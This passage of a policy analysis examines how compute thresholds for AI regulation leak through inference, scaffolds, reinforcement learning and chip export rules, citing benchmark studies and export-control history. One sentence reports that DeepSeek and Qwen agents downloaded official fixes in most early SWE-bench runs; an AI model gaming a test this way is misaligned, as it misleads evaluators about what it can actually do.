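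The AI Security Institute's results are direct evidence of the second gap, since newer models solved harder tasks at budgets far above the usual ones. The evidence for the first gap is weaker. Caparelli Piochi's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance after training with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so the comparison doesn't show that R1 equalled a model above the threshold. Part of R1's gain also came from reinforcement learning, which a limit on all training would count.

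Ruiloba Portilla's data are a better test because training and inference vary separately. At every inference budget, models with more training scored higher. A model below a threshold can therefore match one above it that answers briefly, but not one that also reasons at length. Ord warned in his 2025 essay that a 10²⁴ FLOP model with 10,000 times more inference might perform like a 10²⁷ FLOP model. Ruiloba Portilla considers this less likely because scores level off well before inference grows that much.

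The first gap matters less for the EU because it only needs to identify the most capable models, which will usually combine heavy training with heavy inference. A treaty that bans training runs above a cap has less room for error. If 14 times more inference makes a 10²⁴ FLOP model perform like a 10²⁵ FLOP one, the cap is effectively ten times higher for anyone willing to pay for the inference. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) expect rules based on the model alone to become less effective as gains from inference, scaffolds, and restricted data or tools grow.

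Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for a single call to the model. Auditors would check the declaration against signed specifications and usage logs. Safety testers would evaluate the model at that maximum, and providers would keep full records of its reasoning in high-risk uses. The declaration wouldn't limit anything by itself, but regulators could use it to decide which version of the model to test. For open-weight models, developers would state the figure in the model's documentation, but it wouldn't bind anyone who downloads the weights.

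A per-call budget also leaves out most of the compute that agents use. Caparelli Piochi notes that one agent task can involve hundreds of calls. In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages and used 130 billion tokens. If each message took at least one call, the average call produced at most about 48,000 tokens, which several commercial models already allow in a single answer. OpenAI could therefore have declared an ordinary per-call budget and still used that many tokens on one problem. A useful declaration would have to give the total for a task across all its agents.

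## What do scaffolds add for almost no extra compute?

Even a full count of the tokens an agent team uses would miss improvements that need no extra tokens. A scaffold, the software around a model (often called a harness), can give the model a calculator or a search engine, fetch documents, keep notes between steps or word the instructions better. The model then does more with about the same compute. Other scaffolds use more compute, for example by running a hundred attempts at a problem or coordinating large teams of agents like the one that solved Navier–Stokes. A FLOP count includes that extra inference but misses the gain from a better search tool. Most products combine both kinds of improvement, so a regulator can rarely tell from a published score how much of it came from extra compute.

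### Converting a scaffold into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) expresses such improvements in a common unit, the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the improvement, and a model without it would need an estimated C′ of training compute to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

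They applied this to published results for scaffolds and other techniques, including light fine-tuning. Most had a gain above 5, and many above 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Inference per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| WebGPT: a web browser | over 13 on question answering | 0.01% | unchanged |
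| Retrieval of similar text | over 43 on one text-prediction test, less on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1 times |
| A prompt to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches and learns from its mistakes | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |

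Toolformer, WebGPT and retrieval barely change the compute used per task. The other techniques multiply it, so a limit on inference would count that extra compute. At 0.1 percent of training compute, the fine-tuning for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which MIRI's agreement would require a developer to report a run.

These figures date from 2023 and were rough even then. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Their Toolformer estimate compares a small model with GPT-3, which had a different design and training data. They believe their estimate for step-by-step prompting is too high, because the largest model in that comparison was trained on too little text for its size, and a second set of models showed much smaller gains. For agents, the ratio is often meaningless, because no amount of extra training lets a model edit files without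 a tool for doing so.

Where the ratio does apply, it shows how a scaffold weakens a cap. Suppose a scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some task and uses no extra tokens. A model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP would perform that task like a model trained with 10²⁴. A developer who trained up to a cap of 10²⁴ would get the task performance of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴, about what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. At the threefold yearly rate that MIRI cites, that gain equals about a year and a half of progress. It would probably not carry over to other tasks, just as a calculator doesn't help a model write essays.

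### Experiments that change only the scaffold

More recent studies compare scaffolds on the same model, and some of the differences are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent in a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Six leading models in the standard scaffold were only 4.9 points apart. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among the best models.

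*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and file reading. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also used a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which probably made scaffolds with a separate planning step more useful.

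Few of these comparisons establish how much scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, report that ten identical runs on the easier SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the results of a median of 13 percent of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26 percent. On the larger set of remaining tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

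Some pairings of scaffold and model did differ. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it doesn't prompt a model to continue an answer that hits the length limit. It led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks. Liu and Han also had to cut off internet access, because in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71 percent of attempts. A tool can therefore raise a score without making the system better at the work.

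METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reached a similar result with a different measure, the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple general-purpose loop in 50.7 percent of statistical resamples, about what chance would give. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5 percent.

Both results compare a good scaffold with a plain one that already works. They don't measure the effect of giving a bare model a command line, which probably improves performance far more than any later refinement and takes almost no extra compute.

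### Scaffolds that AI systems write

AI systems can now improve scaffolds themselves. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents running GPT-5.4 read the records of failed attempts and rewrote the scaffold's tools, memory and instructions over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours. GPT-5.4's score on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7 to 77.0 percent, with no change to the weights. But the agents had practised on the same 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the rewritten scaffold scored 75.6 percent, against 75.2 for the starting version. That difference is well within random variation, though the rewritten scaffold used 12 percent fewer tokens.

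In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a version of the method with repeated attempts on a corrected Terminal-Bench. Three models averaged 68.2 percent with the starting scaffold. Rewriting the scaffold over five rounds gave 67.4 percent, while making five attempts and letting the model choose the best gave 72.3 percent. On tasks that the rewriting agents had not seen, the old and new scaffolds both scored 63.2 percent.

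The same researchers got a very different result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games whose rules the player has to discover. They let agents rewrite their own memory, tools and instructions during play. On a scale that compares players' efficiency with a human's, Opus 4.8 rose from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents' changes included tools that compare one screen with the next. Wang and colleagues gave every system 2,000 game actions but did not equalize token use, so extra inference may explain part of the gain. They suggest that scaffolds matter more in games because the tasks are unfamiliar and the feedback is detailed, whereas a command line is enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve.

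A strong model can also write a scaffold for a weak one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave strong models 195 sample questions about what characters in a story believe or want. The best resulting scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy on four tests from 49 to 91 percent. Much of the gain came from moving the reasoning into ordinary code, which needs no AI chips. On one of the tests, fixed rules could answer the questions. The improvement is narrow, but that may be enough for someone with one harmful task in mind.

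### Do better models need scaffolds less?

Several results suggest that scaffolds matter less with each generation of models, which would let drafters mostly ignore them. In late 2024, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40 percent over the best model in a basic scaffold. The gap has since narrowed, but the institute can't tell whether scaffolds have become less useful or the benchmark too easy. Qian and colleagues found smaller gains for a stronger model. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its command line, and then tried a release from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5 came within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest tasks.

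Other evidence contradicts this. Starace predicted before the experiment that the most capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data did not support that prediction. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, Opus 4.8 succeeded 92.3 percent of the time in Claude Code and 69.8 percent in Codex, while the weaker GLM-5.1's success rate varied by less than one point across scaffolds. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the stronger model gained more points.

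Training may explain part of the disagreement. Developers increasingly train models inside particular scaffolds, as Cursor does, and Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points in another. So a scaffold's benefit can move into the weights, and a limit on all training would count the compute used to move it. It is less clear whether training can absorb all of the benefit. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) explores one explanation, that a scaffold adds to a model's effective capacity, so a model would have to be larger or reason in more steps to do the same work alone.

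Scaffolds probably add less than they once did on routine programming, which developers train for heavily, but still add a lot on unfamiliar tasks. That should worry treaty drafters, because few developers would openly train a model for the tasks governments fear most.

### Why no compute limit reaches these gains

A scaffold doesn't change a model's weights, so limits on pretraining or post-training don't count it. A limit on inference restricts how many tokens someone can use, but a better scaffold gets more done with the same number. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in a scaffold called Pi, so its owner could solve twice as many tasks with the same number of tokens by switching to Pi. Higher token use also doesn't reliably indicate a stronger system. Liu and Han found that one GLM model cost three to four times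 as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain.

A limit on research compute would count the compute used to develop a scaffold, but the amount is small. Lin and colleagues' ten rounds involved at least 1,780 attempts at tasks. The starting scaffold used about half a million tokens per attempt on SWE-bench Verified. If these attempts used the same number and the model had a trillion active weights, they took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. The resulting scaffold was a set of text files that anyone could copy for free.

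### Leaving a margin, restricting research or testing again

Drafters can set the cap low enough to leave room for later improvements. If they think 10²⁴ FLOP is the highest safe level and expect scaffolds to be worth a fivefold increase in training compute, they could set the cap at 2 × 10²³. MIRI reasons similarly, though it doesn't calculate a margin for scaffolds. It compares the choice to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, and therefore recommends a cap well below the compute used to train today's strongest models.

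A larger margin makes the cap harder to enforce. To allow for a factor of 20, the cap would have to be 5 × 10²² FLOP, and the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could reach that in about five weeks. MIRI acknowledges that a cap set too low would sacrifice much of AI's value. A margin also doesn't affect existing models, which MIRI's draft leaves in use and which scaffolds can improve too.

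Restricting research would address the cause more directly, but the article on research in MIRI's draft leaves out prompting, and extending it to scaffolds would be very hard. Popular coding scaffolds have more than two releases a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite, and the work needs only programmers and access to a model. Inspectors can interview the few thousand people who know how to train a leading model, but too many people write software around these models to interview them all. A ban on scaffold research would also stop people from making AI cheaper and more reliable in ordinary products.

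The remaining option is to retest existing models as scaffolds improve. Davidson and colleagues recommend that testers use the best available enhancements, treat the result as a lower bound, and add a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy built in a buffer by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 percent of attempts. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it added a margin in time by projecting the trend in its measurements six months ahead, but warned that it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend.

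Repeated tests measure what governments care about, but the results depend on the tester's scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, where 1 is full agreement, though the second estimate is very uncertain. Small tests can also miss real changes. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a tester would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

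A government's options after a bad test result depend on who holds the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for risky uses, remove a tool or withdraw the model. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model, so its developer would have to test it before release and leave a safety margin for scaffolds that don't exist yet.

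## Would a pretraining-only limit push developers toward reinforcement learning and inference?

A pretraining-only limit leaves reinforcement learning, inference and scaffolds unrestricted. Developers that reach the limit can use additional chips for any of these, so it slows them only to the extent that those chips would have improved capability more in pretraining. Developers would still build equally capable models if the alternatives worked as well as pretraining, but would need better algorithms to raise capability further if the alternatives added nothing.

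### How much the substitutes recover

Without a cap, a sensible developer divides its compute so that the last chip adds about as much in one use as in another, because otherwise it would gain by moving chips. A cap slightly below its preferred level of pretraining would therefore hurt it very little. Each further cut would hurt it more than the last, because the developer would be giving up more valuable pretraining for less valuable reinforcement learning.

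Ord's figures allow a rough calculation. He estimates that reinforcement learning compute has to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining. A million is the cube of a hundred. So if a developer pretrains with P and raises its reinforcement learning compute from R₀ to R, the model is about as good as one pretrained with more compute, E, and given only R₀:

E = P × ∛(R/R₀)

With 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to divide, the developer does best by using 3 × 10²⁴ for pretraining and 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. The table shows what happens if a cap forces it to move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. All figures in the table are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

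| Cap on pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Equivalent pretraining (E) |
|---|---|---|
| none (developer uses 3.0) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.5 |

The developer loses about 2 percent under a pretraining cap 10 percent below its plan, and about half under a cap at a third of its plan. Moving the freed compute to reinforcement learning can't offset much of a deep cut because it at most quadruples the compute used for reinforcement learning.

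The cap has a larger effect over time, as developers acquire more chips. Suppose a developer's compute quadruples every year, as Anthropic's compute spending has. Without a cap, both kinds of training grow fourfold, and E grows about 6.3-fold a year. With pretraining frozen and nearly all the compute already in reinforcement learning, E grows only 1.6-fold a year, so four years under the cap would raise E as much as one year without it. If reinforcement learning had twice the return that Ord estimates, as it might with the recipe of Khatri and colleagues, matching one uncapped year would take two and a half years. Neither figure includes better algorithms, which would raise capability with or without the cap, or the flattening that Khatri and colleagues observed within a single setup.

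Chips freed by a pretraining limit would be less useful for extra inference, at least on average. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving customers. Moving all the chips used for those runs to serving customers would have given each customer's task about 28 percent more compute, but making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes at least ten times more per task. A developer could still concentrate the chips on a few hard problems, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes.

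### The shift that happened without a law

Developers have already faced something like a pretraining limit. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* reports that by late 2024, leading companies were finding that models much larger than GPT-4 brought only modest practical gains. Ord suggests that they were running short of high-quality text. The internet held about thirty times as much text as GPT-4's pretraining used, but most of it was low quality. OpenAI turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and its competitors followed within months. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built everything from o1 to the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, these methods supported about 18 months of progress.

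A treaty signed now would probably cause a smaller shift than that episode suggests. Developers could easily multiply the compute they used for reinforcement learning in 2024 because they started with so little. A developer that already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, as xAI did by 2025, has far less room to expand. OpenAI and Cursor have also since returned to pretraining.

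### The H20, a chip built to fit under a limit

US export controls on AI chips are the closest case of a government limiting one kind of computing performance but not another. The first version, in October 2022, covered chips that had both high processing speed and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its H100 and sold the result in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1.

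A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, described the package as an effort to close loopholes. The new rule ignored connections between chips and scored each chip mainly by speed, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 scores about 15,800. Chips scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence, and exporters had to notify the government before shipping many chips that scored between 2,400 and 4,800. Nvidia then produced the H20, which scores 2,368. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) reported that Nvidia "explicitly designed" the product line to comply with the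 curbs.

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's peak speed, but it reads its memory about a fifth faster, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed can matter more for inference, because a chip has to read all of the model's active weights from memory to write each token. If a model has 37 billion active weights of one byte each, the H20 can read them about 108 times a second and the H100 about 90 times, so the H20 would write faster for a single user. The arithmetic for those 108 tokens would use less than 3 percent of the H20's peak speed. Operators narrow the H20's advantage by serving many users at once, since one reading of the weights then produces a token for each of them. But the chip also has to reread stored data about each user's earlier text, which grows with the length of the answer.

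Reasoning models therefore made the H20 more valuable after the rule took effect in November 2023. OpenAI announced o1 ten months later. Once models wrote thousands of words before answering, generating text became a larger share of the world's AI work. Reinforcement learning rollouts also consist of generating text. Ord expects chip export controls in general to become less effective as inference grows, because more companies can supply inference.

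In April 2025, the US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20. Nvidia reported in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, not their use for reasoning models. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restriction also applied to AMD's MI308 and that the H20's high-speed connectivity had raised the concern. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer had buyers for.

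Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the restriction lasted about three months before the administration told Nvidia it could resume sales. On 8 December 2025, President Trump went much further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100 and reads its memory faster than the H20.

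The H20 shows how quickly a supplier can adapt to a limit on one measure. The government took 18 months to restrict the chip and reversed the decision three months later. The case is weaker evidence about AI developers, because the controls limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, not what they computed on them. Nvidia's filings don't show whether customers used H20s for other work in place of pretraining they would otherwise have done. A customer could still pretrain on H20s if it bought six or seven times as many.

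### Where the chip rules stand in December 2026

US export rules now consider memory bandwidth as well as processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of exports to China if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes per second. Exports of chips that do not meet both conditions face a presumption of denial. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X scores about 20,900, so the Bureau evidently set the thresholds to fit chips already on sale. Exporters may also ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as they have shipped to American customers.

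Few of these chips reached China at first. In July, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler had described the number as very small. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, and in November it said it had stopped shipping them. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large imports. The US position hasn't changed, judging by ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), which covers older chips.

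A separate rule took effect on 19 November for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the rule aims to deny them enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so the government no longer treats training as the only concern. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined score of 12 million at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s. At 35 percent of peak speed, they could pretrain a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in six weeks but would need 12 years for 10²⁶.

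Even this rule may restrict pretraining more than inference. It counts data centres together if they share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A Chinese company could apparently rent just under the threshold at several unconnected sites and run a finished model at each, although it couldn't combine them for one large pretraining run. It is less clear whether sites that only send rollouts to a training cluster would count as linked. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, advises data-centre operators to consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and it regards how sites are added up as a key issue for public comment.

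### Do developers keep models below legal thresholds?

Chip sellers design products to fit below limits, but there is no documented case of an AI developer designing a model that way to avoid a law. DeepSeek-R1, Caparelli Piochi's main example of a strong model below the EU's threshold, is weak evidence of avoidance because US restrictions on the chips DeepSeek used already gave it an obvious reason to save compute.

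The available figures are mixed. Tens of models were about to pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in April 2026, which suggests developers were not avoiding it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, however, used less than the 10²⁶ FLOP at which California's law applies. Anthropic might have chosen that size for legal reasons, but cheaper training and inference would explain it equally well.

Economists usually detect this kind of avoidance by looking for bunching, an unusual number of cases just below a line and a gap just above it. For AI, that would require reliable training figures for many models, and most developers don't publish them. Existing laws are also a weak test, because crossing the European or Californian threshold means more paperwork, testing and disclosure, which cost little compared with a training run worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A treaty that banned runs above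 a threshold would give developers a much stronger reason to stay below it and improve their models in other ways. The H20 is a closer comparison, because Nvidia would have lost the sale if the chip had crossed the line.

### Software progress that waits for a training run

A limit might also fail when it ends. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues that if governments only delay training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods and a "software overhang" of unused progress will build up. Capability could then jump when the runs resume. In the meantime, other companies could copy the unused methods or China could steal them. Lifland therefore wants to slow research as well, with auditors checking how companies use their compute.

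At the threefold yearly improvement MIRI cites, the first run after a two-year ban on new training would perform like one with nine times the compute, not counting any chips added during the ban.

A pretraining-only cap would build up less of an overhang than a full pause. Developers could keep pretraining below the cap and apply new methods as they found them, including in reinforcement learning and inference. Capability would keep rising, which would weaken the limit while it lasted but make the jump in capability smaller when it ended. Methods that help only in very large pretraining runs would still accumulate unused.

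*Cruxes for overhang*, a post on LessWrong, sets out two conditions for a burst of progress after a limit on training compute. The policy has to end or fail suddenly, and progress has to be able to catch up with where it would have been. Raising a cap in steps would avoid the first condition. The second depends on how much of software progress requires large experiments, because researchers who can't test an idea at scale may not find out that it works.

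Two models of AI progress differ on whether it can accelerate without more compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that AI systems have taken over AI research and that the amount of compute stays constant. Its simulations suggest that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and possibly more than ten times, though Forethought warns against trusting the exact numbers. If so, a cap on any kind of training compute would not limit the main source of progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress comes from investment in compute. They derive that the length of tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth of compute would halve the growth in task length. Their model assumes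 that software alone cannot accelerate progress, and it relies on both trends having been constant from 2019 to 2025.

Even if Whitfill and colleagues are right, a pretraining-only cap would slow progress less than their result suggests, because it would limit only one part of training compute and developers could still run as many experiments as their chips allow.

### Why a leaky limit could still slow progress

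Khatri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model, so a cap on pretraining also reduces what a developer gets from each chip it moves to reinforcement learning. The formula above treats that return as the same for every base model, so it probably understates how much a developer loses from a deep cut in pretraining.

Ord estimates that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP to post-train Grok 4, ten times the EU's threshold for a whole model, and writes that performance didn't seem to improve significantly as a result. He calls this evidence inconclusive. xAI may have used a poor method.

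Pretraining is also improving quickly again. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a graph of pretraining results published by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as showing "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so. A limit would therefore take away something that is now working well for developers, which wasn't so clear in late 2024.

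Pachocki uses the graph to argue for a new kind of limit. Developers would agree not to go below common thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Better pretraining algorithms weaken a FLOP cap, but they wouldn't weaken this limit because it applies to the result of pretraining and not to the compute used. Like a cap on pretraining compute, though, it wouldn't restrict reinforcement learning or inference, and Pachocki lists advances outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties. The others are that companies' figures are hard to compare, that perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

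Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game a perplexity limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. They conclude that the limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development, and could be part of a better scheme. They prefer a cap on the compute that companies use for research into more capable AI. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that holding this to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by a year. There is no comparable estimate for a pretraining-only limit.

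Some delay is likely even if the substitutes eventually prove good. A comment on *Cruxes for overhang* points out that researchers can't switch at once from making runs larger to making them more efficient, so a compute limit would still delay progress moderately. Chip controls suggest how much leaks can weaken a limit. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise the American lead over China in available compute from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. By that estimate, the leaks and licences halve the lead but still leave it at sixfold. Some of that remaining lead would probably exist without controls, because American companies spend more on chips.

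## What would a limit on inference cost?

If a treaty limits only pretraining, developers can shift to inference, so a government might want to cap inference too. A cap on training delays future products, but a cap on inference takes away services that people already use. The size of that loss depends on what the cap applies to.

### The income that depends on inference

AI developers earn most of their money by running models for customers. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and another $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion in the same quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). At their third-quarter pace, the two companies would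 earn a combined $107 billion or so a year, roughly a thousandth of the world's output.

Much of this income comes from other businesses. The number of companies paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies would also lose sales under an inference cap.

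In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill on serving customers, and each dollar of that spending brought in more than $5 of revenue. A limit that idled a dollar's worth of the chips that serve customers would cost Anthropic several dollars in sales, unless it raised its prices.

The cost of a limit on inference would probably include the chips it left idle. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) puts the company's committed infrastructure spending at $900.9 billion, more than thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The October version of the prospectus listed seven contracts worth $630 billion, and Tully reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of that, even if it never uses the capacity. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn's *Anthropic's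 S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) points out. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also beginning to set up its own data centres, so a limit would leave it owning some of the idle hardware.

OpenAI has less room to absorb such a loss. Its adjusted losses grew along with its revenue in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

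### The speed ceilings in chips and tokens

*A Narrow Path* would ban computing speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and Aguirre's proposal would ban them above 10²⁰. These limits equal the peak speed of about 10,100 and 101,000 H100s.

The amount of text those chips could produce depends mainly on the size of the model. The estimates below assume two operations per active weight for each token and chips that run at 10 percent of their peak speed. They leave out the computation for processing prompts and documents, so real output would be lower, possibly several times lower. The first model size is that of DeepSeek-V3. The second, a trillion active weights, is a guess at the size of a leading model.

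| | Ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 10,100 | 101,000 |
| Share of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 0.6% | 6% |
| Electricity, at that fleet's rate per chip | 11 megawatts | 113 megawatts |
| Tokens per second, 37 billion active weights | 14 million | 135 million |
| Tokens per second, a trillion active weights | 500,000 | 5 million |

If a billion people shared the higher ceiling, the large model could write each of them about 430 tokens a day, or some 300 words. The smaller model could write nearly 12,000 tokens for each person, enough for a long conversation. Under the lower ceiling, the large model could write about 30 words per person a day.

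OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents generated an average of 410,000 tokens a second. On the same assumptions, the run would have stayed under the lower ceiling if nothing else had been running. So a ceiling far too low for a popular chatbot would still allow 10,000 agents to work on one hard problem, which is the kind of use governments may worry about most.

### A cluster, a model or a company

About half of OpenAI's compute served customers in 2025. If the same share held for its fleet at the end of that year, 850,000 H100-equivalents were serving customers.

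A ceiling on each cluster would hardly affect these chips, since OpenAI could split them into more clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each were as fast as an H100, they would all fit in about 200 clusters at the higher ceiling.

A ceiling on all copies of a model combined would limit the most popular models. OpenAI could respond by offering nine models, each just under the 10²⁰ ceiling. The treaty would then need a test for when two models count as different. Otherwise, a developer could fine-tune one model nine ways and count each version separately.

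The strictest version applies to a company as a whole. Under the 10²⁰ ceiling, OpenAI could keep about 12 percent of the chips that serve its customers, and under the 10¹⁹ ceiling about 1 percent. But some customers would move to smaller companies still below the ceiling, so total use would fall by less than OpenAI's. A developer could also license its model to several cloud companies, each with its own ceiling. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales already go through cloud marketplaces, so negotiators would have to decide whose ceiling the chips serving those customers count toward.

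### If the limit covers only training

A limit on training alone would free some chips to serve customers. This would be very profitable if Anthropic's revenue per dollar of serving compute held up, but that assumes customers want more than developers can now supply. OpenAI may be short of customers as well as chips. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that sales had not grown in two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below the company's projections. The limit would also free only a modest number of chips if it covered only final training runs, which took about 7 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024.

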